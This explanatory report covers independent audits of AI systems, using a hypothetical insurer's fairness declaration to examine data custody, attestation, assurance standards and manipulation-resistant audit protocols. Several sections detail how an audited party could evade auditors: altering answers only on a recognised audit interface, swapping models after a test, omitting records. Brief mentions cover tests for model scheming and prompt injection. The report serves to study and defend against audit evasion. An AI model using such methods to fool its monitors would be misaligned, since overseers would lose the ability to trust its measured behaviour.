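# Independent verification of AI accountability: who holds the data, who computes the score, and how the result is attested

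## What an independent check of an AI system must establish

In an independent check of an AI system, an auditor from outside the company that built or runs the system examines whether a statement about it is true. The statement may concern safety (the model refuses to help build weapons), fairness (a lending model treats two groups alike) or identity (customers get the model they pay for). The company whose system or conduct is being examined is the audited party. Accountants have long done such checks for company finances, and testing laboratories for consumer products. AI companies commonly test their own systems and publish the scores. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) observed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that outsiders have had to take those scores at face value, because repeating the tests is costly or impossible.

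Much of the vocabulary dates from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), a paper with 59 authors. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethics principles, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the organisations followed them. The paper called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out false and that outsiders can check against evidence. Its ten recommendations covered institutions (outside auditors, rewards for people who find flaws), software (records of how developers built and used a system) and hardware (chips with built-in security). The aim was to show that claims were likely to be true, not to prove them, and the paper cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

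The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) makes AI companies responsible for showing that their systems perform as claimed, throughout the systems' lives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities that often go by the same name: verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or company whether or not anyone has made a claim about it.

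Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide claims and declares that the model approves two groups of customers at rates no more than five percentage points apart. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* has a similar threshold for life insurers' decisions on applications. Under the draft, an insurer would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and location, then use a regression to compare approvals of Hispanic, Black and Asian Pacific Islander applicants with approvals of White applicants. If a statistically significant difference reached five percentage points, the insurer would look for the variables responsible. The insurer would run these tests itself and report the results to the regulator.

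Colorado released that draft for comment in September 2023, according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025), but has not adopted it. In October 2025, *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (Colorado Division of Insurance, 2025) excused life insurers from describing such tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, though the regulator still expected descriptions in later years. The version of June 10, 2026 extends the waiver until the regulator adopts a testing standard, according to ResourcePro's summary, *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Meanwhile, a separate governance rule requires life, car and health insurers to correct any unfair racial discrimination that testing detects.

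### Four choices

Anyone designing a check of the insurer's declaration must settle four matters: who holds the test data and records, who runs the test and computes the score, how others can know that the reported result is the real one, and how anyone can compare the model's later behaviour with the declaration. Suppose that in one year the model approved 8,200 of 10,000 claims from group A and 7,400 of 10,000 from group B. The approval rates are 82% and 74%, so the gap is 8 points and the declaration is false. The insurer could hide this if it had sole control of any one of the four matters.

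If the insurer alone holds the records, it can leave 600 of group B's refused claims out of the file it gives the auditor, claiming, for example, that they were duplicates or incomplete forms. From that file, the auditor would correctly calculate group B's rate as 7,400 out of 9,400, or 78.7%, and the gap would shrink to 3.3 points. Colorado's draft would have required insurers to report how many applications they received, how many they tested and why they left any out. That would help, but the insurer would still supply all these figures. Bank records would not reveal the missing refusals either, because refused claims produce no payments. The auditor needs evidence that the insurer does not control, such as refusal letters held by claimants.

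Cryptography can solve part of this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A commitment is a published value, often built from a hash, that prevents a party from later swapping a hidden file unnoticed. If an insurer publishes a commitment to its claims records on December 31, an auditor in February can use it to detect whether the insurer has since dropped 600 refusals, but not whether it dropped them before publishing the commitment.

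The audited party may also know too much about the test set, which is the collection of prompts or cases an auditor uses to score a system. An insurer that sees the test set in advance can tune its model to pass. But the most relevant cases are real customers' claims, which the insurer already has and may have good reason not to share.

Complete records are not enough if only the insurer calculates the rates. Suppose the 8,200 and 7,400 approvals are claims it paid in full, and it partly paid another 100 claims from group A and 400 from group B. If those count as approvals, the rates become 83% and 78%, exactly 5 points apart, and the declaration holds. Either way of counting is defensible, and a reader who sees only "5 points" cannot tell which one the insurer used. Under the Colorado draft, a 5-point gap would have triggered further testing if it was statistically significant. The draft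 limited insurers' choice of method by prescribing the regression, but it let them decide whether to adjust for policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use, provided that the report listed the adjustments.

An auditor can avoid relying on the insurer's arithmetic by running the model. This requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs but not see the model, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields evidence about the particular system and works regardless of the system's internal design. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more. These positions are compatible, since a minimum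 may not be sufficient. Black-box access alone is not enough to check the insurer's declaration, because the declaration concerns real claims and the auditor also needs those claims as inputs.

An auditor's findings can also be changed or selectively reported before anyone else sees them. If the insurer controls the findings, it may publish a summary that gives a 4-point gap when the auditor found the 8-point one, or it may commission tests of three versions of the model and publish only the best result. Brundage and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information. They add that public material rarely lets a reader tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

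An auditor's signature on the full result reveals whether anyone has altered the number. A transparency log, a public record that people can add to but cannot delete from unnoticed, guards against the loss of a result. It covers only the results entered in it, so the rules would have to require the auditor to register each test before it starts. Running the calculation in an enclave keeps it out of both parties' control. An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering its memory. It can run the insurer's model on the auditor's test set without either party seeing the other's files.

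Even a complete, correct and public result can go out of date. Suppose the gap really is 4 points in February, and the insurer installs a cheaper model in March. Under the Colorado draft, the insurer's report would give the name and version of each model it tested, but the insurer writes those labels and can leave an old one on a new model. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one declared, tested or paid for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines it in language models sold over the internet, where customers see only the answers and have trouble noticing a swap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a statistical test for substitution that compares a service with a reference fingerprint of the declared model's behaviour.

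Honest insurers face a similar difficulty. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and software and users change their behavior. After a flood, for example, different customers claim for different things, and the gap may exceed 5 points even though nobody has changed the model. Someone therefore has to recompute the rates on fresh claims as well as check the model's identity. If only the insurer sees those claims, the problem of custody returns. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, December 4).

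None of these checks would detect a second, undeclared model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is about agreements between states, treats the search for undeclared uses of computing power as a separate task from checking the declared ones. The insurer's equivalent would be an unreported tool that handles its most expensive claims.

### Two meanings of attestation

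People who work on these checks use the word attestation for two different things. An accountant means a signed professional opinion on a company's claim, which is more clearly called an assurance report. *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the software-security foundation OpenSSF, gives a general definition of the term as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of specified requirements. The decision is the important part here. An auditor of the insurer would read claim files, ask what happened to the 600 refusals, argue about part-payments, and then sign an opinion on whether the declaration is fair. Such an opinion can cover questions of judgement. Its reliability depends on the auditor's competence, independence and access, and it describes only the period the auditor examined, so it cannot establish which model the insurer is using to decide claims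 tonight.

Chip engineers use "attestation" in a much narrower sense. The glossary entry *attestation* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a digital signature over a set of measurements stored securely in hardware, which the requester then validates. The measurements are typically hashes of the software the machine has loaded. In remote attestation, the signed measurements go to a distant party, who can use them to check which program the chip is running. *RFC 9334*, an internet architecture for remote attestation published by the RFC Editor, describes one use in which a network operator wants trustworthy reports on the hardware and software of the machines on its network.

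*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to AI tests by having the chip sign the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test set. For the insurer, the signed message would establish that a specific program, given a specific model and claims file, returned 3.3 points. The message would still be true if the 600 refusals were missing from the file. Anyone who relies on it must also trust the hardware maker.

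Insurance regulators use "attestation" in a third sense. In Colorado, an insurer that does not use outside consumer data files an attestation saying so, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* gives guidance on its format. This attestation is the insurer's own declaration, unsupported by any independent opinion or measurement.

### Correct computation, right measure, same system

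Readers can easily infer more from a signed result than it supports. Three separate findings are involved: that a program computed the gap correctly, that the gap was the right thing to measure, and that the model now deciding claims is the one that was measured.

Cryptographic methods are strongest at showing that a computation was done correctly. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. South and colleagues use such proofs to show that a model with fixed, secret weights reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. The proofs do not show whether those inputs resemble the insurer's customers.

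Which measure to use is open to argument. Colorado's method of estimating race from names and locations will put some people in the wrong group, which can distort the gap. Equal approval rates may also mislead. If group B's claims were better documented on average, equal rates could mean that the model treats group B worse. An auditor with black-box access might submit pairs of invented claims, identical except for the customer's name. The model might treat both claims in every pair the same, yet approve real claims at rates 8 points apart because those claims differ in other ways. Both findings would be correct, but only the rates on real claims test the declaration. Baker and colleagues similarly note that, for safety rules, a verifier can confirm that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, but deciding whether that limit addresses the policy concern takes a separate analysis.

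To show that the system in use is the one measured, a check has to connect the test with later decisions. A regulator could compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model on the insurer's servers, but if the insurer supplies both hashes, the regulator has to trust the insurer. Remote attestation from the servers would be better evidence, and Schnabl and colleagues design their system to tie each later reply to the audited model and its score. A match shows that the insurer is running the tested model, but the test is of little use if it measured the wrong thing.

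### Five views of what to rely on

People who agree that a company's word is not enough disagree about what should replace it. Some would have the developer run the tests, because it knows the system and already holds the data, and have an outsider review the methods and results, much as in the Colorado draft. Others want auditors to test the product from outside, through black-box access or public channels, so that no finding depends on the developer's help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues favour auditors inside the company, with secure access to confidential records, staff and models, and grade the resulting confidence on four AI Assurance Levels. Schnabl and colleagues would run the test in protected hardware, so that the developer and the auditor need not trust each other as long as both trust the chip's maker. South and colleagues rely on mathematical proof, as does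 *FairZK* (2025) for fairness scores. Such proofs remove the need to trust whoever ran the calculation, but they cover only what can be expressed as a calculation.

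## The case for developer-run tests with outside review

A developer can test its own model in ways that outsiders cannot easily match. Its engineers have the weights, training records and intermediate versions, and they know which earlier results looked odd. They also have the computing power for large tests and can work with dangerous material, such as questions about making pathogens, without sending it to anyone else. Supporters of this approach therefore argue that the developer should run the tests, and that outsiders should review its methods and confirm selected results. The insurer has a similar advantage because its staff know, for example, why a particular claim was marked as a duplicate.

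The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's version of the argument. The Forum is an association of companies that build the most advanced models, and the document describes practices its members use or have considered. A member's own staff first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to substantially help someone develop biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards and test those too. The Forum wants outside assessment to complement this work, not replace it.

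### What outside assessors do

The Forum uses "confirmation" to mean checking the developer's own tests. An assessor may rerun a test with the same prompts and scoring rules, usually where a result is surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a developer's report that its model falls just short of being able to do AI research on its own. Reruns can expose coding errors, biased scoring and scores that shift when someone slightly rewords a prompt. They also take a lot of time and computing power, and because a model's answers vary from run to run, scores may differ even when both tests were run honestly.

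An assessor can also check results without running anything, by asking whether the test measures the right ability. Developers often test hacking skill with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden string. A reviewer might object that these exercises reward puzzle-solving more than real attack skills. Other reviewers check the developer's whole argument, from test results to the decision to release the model, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

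The Forum uses the term "robustness" for assessments in which assessors choose their own methods. METR, a research organisation, has its own tasks for measuring whether models can do AI research, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Other testers attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum also counts "supplementation" as third-party assessment, such as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer to use internally. This is useful, but it does not check the developer's claims.

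The Forum bases the amount of outside review a model needs largely on how dangerous the model may be. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below the thresholds, while one near or above them might also warrant tests by independent methods. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but the developer's own tests determine how far the model seems to be from a threshold. A test that understates the model's abilities therefore also reduces the scrutiny that might expose the mistake.

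The Forum argues against wider access mainly on security grounds. It would give assessors only the minimum information they need and protect training data and weights as sensitive intellectual property. Detailed documents about safeguards could help someone get around them, and some methods of drawing out a model's abilities could reveal sensitive information. Assessors may sometimes need a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one, and the Forum expects them to show they can protect such material before receiving it. It does not estimate how likely a leak is. It acknowledges that few organisations can do these assessments to a high standard, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

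### How an assurance engagement works

Accountants have a well-developed procedure for checking a statement that someone else has prepared. For subjects other than past financial statements, many follow the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022). Masomo Msingi's *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* lists five elements of an engagement: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a report. For the insurer, the three parties are its management, the auditor and the people who will rely on the report, such as customers or a regulator.

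Management first makes a statement it is willing to sign, in this case the insurer's declaration about approval rates. It then needs criteria, the rules for deciding whether the statement is true. These must specify which insurance claims to include, how the insurer assigns customers to groups, and whether a part-payment is an approval. The insurer's declaration is true only if part-payments count as approvals.

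An auditor should accept a company's criteria only if they are suitable. IRBA's *SAAEPS 1*, guidance from South Africa's audit regulator on sustainability reports, treats suitable criteria as a precondition for taking on the work, along with an appropriate subject matter and a rational purpose. For AI, the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that it can be hard to decide what to measure because there is no comprehensive framework, and that the vendor has to start by considering its own risks. A company that has overlooked a risk may therefore propose criteria that omit it.

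Next the auditor gathers evidence, usually from a sample. Suppose the insurer has left the 600 refusals out of its file. If the auditor picks claims from the file and traces them back to the original forms, every one will match, because the sample can't include the missing claims. To detect the omission, the auditor has to pick claims from a record made when customers first filed them, such as a call-centre log, and look for each one in the file. The missing claims are 6% of group B's 10,000, so a random sample of 25 group B claims from the log has about a 21% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has about a 2% chance.

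The log is useful only if whoever prepared the file could not also edit the log. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describe a similar check for models, in which auditors compare the company's list of models with training logs, model repositories and deployment systems to see whether any are missing from the list.

Finally, the auditor signs an opinion at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, according to ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states positively that the insurer's statement is fair. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves more risk, so the auditor typically reports only having found nothing to suggest that the statement is wrong. The standard sets no sample sizes, but a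 sample of 25 might suit a limited engagement and a sample of 60 a reasonable one. At both levels, the auditor relies on professional judgement, according to the accounting firm MHA.

If the sample turns up missing refusals, the auditor would extend the search and ask the insurer to correct its figures. An insurer that declined could expect a modified opinion, meaning that the auditor disagrees with the figures or could not obtain enough evidence. The auditor can do all this without running the model, because the declaration concerns decisions that the insurer has already made and recorded. Checking a claim that a model will refuse to help build weapons, however, requires someone to run tests, because records of ordinary use may contain few serious attempts to get that help.

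### What current certificates cover

Companies can already buy several kinds of outside review for their AI, but most examine the organisation more closely than the model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. According to Nexurion's consultancy guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the company defines the scope and declares which of the standard's 38 controls apply to it. An auditor from an accredited certification body then samples evidence that the management system addresses those controls. A companion standard covers the certifiers, including how they calculate audit time and when they return for follow-up audits, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

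An insurer could hold this certificate even if its model had an 8-point gap. The auditor would check that the insurer had a working procedure for finding and handling unfair outcomes, but would not need to recompute the approval rates. The insurer would supply the scope, the list of applicable controls and most of the records.

Many software vendors already undergo a SOC 2 examination, an assurance engagement in which independent accountants assess controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the criteria. In the more demanding version, Type II, the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of six to twelve months (Fini, *What is the AIUC-1 standard*). At the insurer, the auditor might pick 20 changes to the claims software and check that the right person approved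 each one. The company supplies the description of the system that appears in the report, so a model it leaves out is likely to escape the examination.

The AICPA is revising SOC 2. Its draft criteria are open for comment until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). It has separately proposed new criteria for the system description, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects the revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI, but a criterion about controlling AI would not by itself set a limit on the insurer's approval gap.

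AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI, launched it in 2025 to certify agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or making purchases. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. AIUC first looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for faults such as false statements, data leaks and unsafe tool use, and for vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process typically takes four to eight weeks.

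Under AIUC-1, an outsider runs some of the tests instead of only reviewing the developer's. AIUC also repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. But Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results. The vendor decides which agent to certify, and AIUC-1 has no definition of an agent to constrain that choice. For some controls, paperwork may be enough. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists a requirement to "implement or document guardrails" against misuse for cyberattacks.

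In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly retests. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. It would give a buyer evidence about the vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour under test. The buyer would still need to check that the two reports cover the same system, since a vendor can define the scope of each.

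### Sound controls and a faulty model

An auditor can correctly find that a company's controls work even when its model does something the company says it doesn't. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors select a sample of models and confirm that each went through adversarial testing and a bias assessment before release. At the insurer, they might find a signed bias assessment for every version. But if each assessment only compared invented claims that were identical except for the customer's name, the model could pass every time and still have an 8-point gap on real claims.

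Assurance on the approval rates themselves would have caught this, so the objection applies to opinions about controls rather than to assurance in general. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* reports that accounting firms already offer services such as testing whether a model meets specific performance criteria. But when an engagement is voluntary, the company decides which kind to buy and may decide which of its test results to publish.

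Readers may also mistake a narrow opinion for a broad one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a limited scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells these assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards for them, but KPMG's certification illustrates the danger. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms with an "AIUC-1 certified AI capability". The certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG's staff to record their expertise and went through more than 900 technical tests. It provides no evidence about any other AI the firm uses. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli told reporters that the certification was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks, according to CFO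 Dive.

Clearer reports would reduce this problem. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered. If reports listed these details, a customer with a home insurance claim would see that the insurer's certificate applied only to the model that handles car claims.

Defenders of process reviews reply that these reviews catch failures no benchmark would. Tracing claims from the call-centre log can expose refusals missing from the insurer's file, but recalculating the gap from that file cannot. Reviewers also can't tell from a score whether the test was too hard to detect a dangerous ability or whether the developer ignored contradictory results, both of which the Forum lists among the faults reviewers look for. Process reviews can also cover the months after a test, because change records should show whether anyone tested a replacement model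 before installing it.

These are good reasons to examine processes, but they do not show that a company with good processes has a well-behaved model. The Forum itself cautions that safeguards may not work the way documents describe. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a review that combines interviews with a system's leaders, builders, users and others with an examination of its data, models and test results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a housing-assistance allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about the review. They found early evidence that it can identify problems specific to a system. They did not try to establish that better processes cause better outcomes, which they say would take long-term studies across many fields. Their review covers both processes and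 outcomes because they regard each as an incomplete signal of a system's quality.

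## The case for testing from outside without the developer's help

Anyone can open an account with a chatbot company, ask a thousand questions and publish the answers. The company does not choose the questions or the date, and it cannot hold back the report. The tester also uses the same product as customers, including any filters and hidden instructions the company has added to the model. Supporters of outside testing think this independence matters more than the inside knowledge the tester lacks.

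The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide an example. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. For Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the figure was one in three. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used the interface programmers use to build Claude into their own products, where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website. Testers can avoid this dispute by using only the channel that customers use, or settle it by testing both.

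Outside testers still face practical limits. A company can close accounts that send a suspicious number of questions, and a customer sees only a small part of what a large platform does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers adequate access to public data, but the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had fallen short (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

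The insurer is harder to test than a chatbot. Only policyholders can file claims, and filing a fake one may be fraud. A tester could collect decision letters from real claimants, but people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer them. A regulator could instead order the insurer to open a special interface for test claims. The regulator would have all the access it needed, but the insurer would know which claims were tests.

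### Measuring the approval gap

The approval gap is the share of group A's claims that the model approves minus the share of group B's. Computer scientists call it the demographic parity gap. Its true value covers every claim the model might receive, so an auditor can only estimate it by sending a test set and counting:

estimated gap = (approvals in A ÷ cases in A) − (approvals in B ÷ cases in B)

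The system passes if the gap, in either direction, is no larger than a tolerance the auditor set in advance. The calculation uses only the model's decisions, so nobody has to work out which claims deserved approval. This makes the gap easy to measure, but Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) say in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that it also makes the gap the easiest fairness measure for a company to manipulate.

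Suppose a regulator sends the insurer 400 claims, 200 from each group, and the model approves 160 from group A and 148 from group B. The approval rates, 80% and 74%, differ by 6 points, so the insurer fails a test that allows a difference of at most 5 points.

With a sample of 400 claims, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 14 points. Narrowing that range to one point either side of the estimate would take about 27,000 claims. Even if nobody cheats, chance can make an honest insurer fail or a discriminatory one pass.

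### When the company recognises the test

Suppose the insurer sees the 400 test claims arrive and alters some answers before returning them, while its customers still get the unaltered model. Each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a point. The gap is one point too wide, so two changes are enough. The insurer can refuse two more claims from group A, lowering that group's rate to 79%, or approve two more from group B, raising that group's rate to 75%. Either way, the gap falls to 5 points and the insurer passes.

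The general rule follows from the same reasoning. One change moves a group's rate by one divided by the size of the group, so it has most effect in the smaller group. To close the excess, the company must change at least

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up to a whole number. The "true gap" here is the one the unaltered model would show on the test set. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that no company can manage with fewer. Lopsided test sets make cheating easier still. If group B supplied only 40 of the 400 claims, each changed answer there would shift its rate by 2.5 points, and a single change would do. Hiding the 8-point gap found in the insurer's yearly records would take six changes in the evenly split set.

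The insurer would need to know which claims are tests and which group each claimant belongs to. Neither is difficult to find out, because auditors usually have to notify a platform before they start, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, and a company can often guess a person's group from their name.

An auditor can set a trap by including control cases, for which it already knows how the company's real model decides. If the company alters one of them, the auditor sees the discrepancy. The chance of catching at least one alteration is

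1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of cases in the test set, m the number of answers the company changes, k the number of control cases, and q the chance that a control case looks to the company like any other. A control case picked at random has a chance of m/n of being one the company changed, and q lowers this because the company will leave alone any control case it recognises. The expression in brackets is therefore the chance that one control case shows nothing. Raising it to the power k gives the chance that all of them show nothing.

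With 400 cases and 20 control cases, the chances of detection are:

| Answers changed | Company recognises no control case (q = 1) | Company recognises half (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 14% |
| 40 | 88% | 64% |

Control cases are better at catching a company that needs to make many changes than one that needs to make only a few. Adding more control cases improves detection slowly. To have a 90% chance of catching a company that makes two changes among 400 cases, the auditor would need to know the real answers to about 270 of them, which would leave little for the audit to find out.

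To get those answers, Godinot and colleagues suggest paying members of the public to label cases or submitting the cases to the company's public interface. Hired labellers give the answer they think is correct, but an honest insurer's model sometimes gets cases wrong. If the model differed from the labellers on one claim in ten, 20 control cases would show at least one mismatch 88% of the time, even without cheating. The auditor should instead compare the answer returned in the audit with the answer the model gave a customer. Claimants' decision letters would provide the customer's answer, but the insurer has already handled those claims and may recognise them.

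### Comparing the audit interface with a second source

Without any outside reference, the auditor is stuck. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who sees only the company's audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. ("Fairwashing" means making a system look fair when it is not.)

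Suppose the company knows the test cases and the measure. If its real model passes, it returns the real answers. If the real model fails, the company looks for another set of answers that would pass. If no such set exists, every company would fail, so the test is useless. Otherwise, the company returns that set, and the auditor receives exactly what a fair model could have sent. The auditor cannot tell from the answers whether the real model passed, and sending more questions through the same interface does not help.

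Their remedy is to compare the audit interface with a source that the company cannot easily tailor to the auditor, such as its public website. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The company opens an audit interface, as the regulator requires.
2. The auditor submits its test cases.
3. The company decides whether to answer with its real model or a specially prepared one.
4. The auditor collects the answers.
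5. The auditor gathers decisions from the second source, matches them to answers from the audit interface and counts the mismatches.
6. The auditor gives two separate verdicts, on whether the answers are fair and on whether the company manipulated them.

Separate verdicts are useful to a regulator, because discriminating and deceiving an auditor may call for different penalties.

The two sources are hard to match because they rarely record the same things. In one of the paper's examples, a recruitment tool's audit interface has a field for gender, but the public application form has only a name field. The auditor can guess gender from the last letters of the first name, a rule that was right for 94.2% of the people in the paper's data. Wrong guesses will cause some mismatches even when the company is honest, about seven on average in 127 comparisons. The auditor therefore flags a company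 only at about a dozen mismatches, a number that honest companies would seldom reach.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this in a simulation with US census data. Their model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it gave women a positive answer only 24% as often as men. The simulated company then changed some of the women's negative answers to positive ones, but only on the audit interface. At a manipulation rate of 32%, the interface passed the fairness test, which required women to get positive answers at least 80% as often as men. The auditor spent 127 of its 750 queries on comparison and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The formula printed in the paper gives near-certain detection for the same inputs, so the 70% is only a rough guide. Each query spent on comparison also leaves one fewer for measuring unfairness.

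The auditor must estimate the error rate of its guesses from independent data, such as a census. If the company supplied this rate, it could overstate it, and the auditor would then attribute the mismatches to its own wrong guesses. The company must also not recognise the auditor on the public side. Auditors can make recognition harder by changing network addresses and imitating ordinary users' habits, though a determined company may still spot them.

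Such comparisons have already revealed problems. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's research interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. The researchers could detect these discrepancies only because they had the public interface to compare against. The discrepancies do not prove deceit, since faulty software or a delayed update could also cause them.

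### Using what the auditor knows about the task

An auditor without a second source may still know what good answers look like. If an insurer refuses sound claims from group A to narrow its gap, its answers become less accurate, and an auditor holding claims that independent experts have already judged might notice. *Robust ML Auditing* examines this defence, in which the auditor compares the company's answers with the auditor's own labels and suspects manipulation if the error rate exceeds a threshold.

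The auditor has to keep the labels secret from the company. If the company knows them, it can choose answers that are fair enough to pass and accurate enough to look honest. Auditors therefore can't use public datasets, which is one reason they keep private test sets.

The method can fail even with secrecy. If the experts would approve exactly the same share of claims in both groups, an insurer that narrows its gap may move closer to the experts' answers, so cheating makes it look more accurate. In the paper's mathematical model, the chance of detection in this case is zero.

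In experiments, simulated companies were also able to hide unfairness from an auditor. The researchers trained models to predict employment from census records and to recognise features such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. The companies then altered their models' answers with four standard methods for making models fairer. Depending on the model and the method, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between two groups. Increasing the test set from 100 cases to 5,000 prevented this for smiles, because models agree closely on what a smile is and altered answers stand out. In the other tasks shown, some unfairness stayed hidden however many cases the auditor used. Honest models had error rates of roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the task and the type of model. The insurer's two changed answers would raise its error rate by half a point at most, which is far too little to notice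 among that many errors.

An auditor might also use each answer to choose the next question, concentrating on the cases that reveal most about the model. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) consider a company that answers honestly during the audit and afterwards installs a different model. The new model gives the same answers on the tested cases, so repeating the test would not reveal the change. They prove that if the company's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random.

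A fully flexible model's answer to one case does not constrain its answer to another. If the auditor has tested a tenth of all possible cases in each group, two models that agree on every tested case can still differ in their approval gaps between groups by 180 percentage points, out of a maximum of 200. That figure depends only on the number of cases tested in each group. Real models are less flexible, but in experiments with four model families on three datasets, the more flexible ones left more room for manipulation. Godinot and colleagues hoped their results would persuade policymakers to give regulators more than black-box access.

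### Hiding the test set inside a larger one

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 lets the company know that an audit is under way but not which cases count. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company runs its model on all of them, stores the answers and sends the auditor a commitment to the stored table.
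3. The auditor picks the real test set at random from the candidates and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which they are.
4. The auditor calculates the approval gap and compares it with the tolerance.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up a record without the database's owner learning which one. In outline, the auditor writes a list of zeros with a single one in the position of the answer it wants, encrypts the list and sends it to the company. The company multiplies its table by the list, which it can do without decrypting the list. The zeros cancel every other entry, and the auditor decrypts what remains. The version used here also lets the auditor check that the answers come from the table the company committed to, so the company cannot revise them halfway through.

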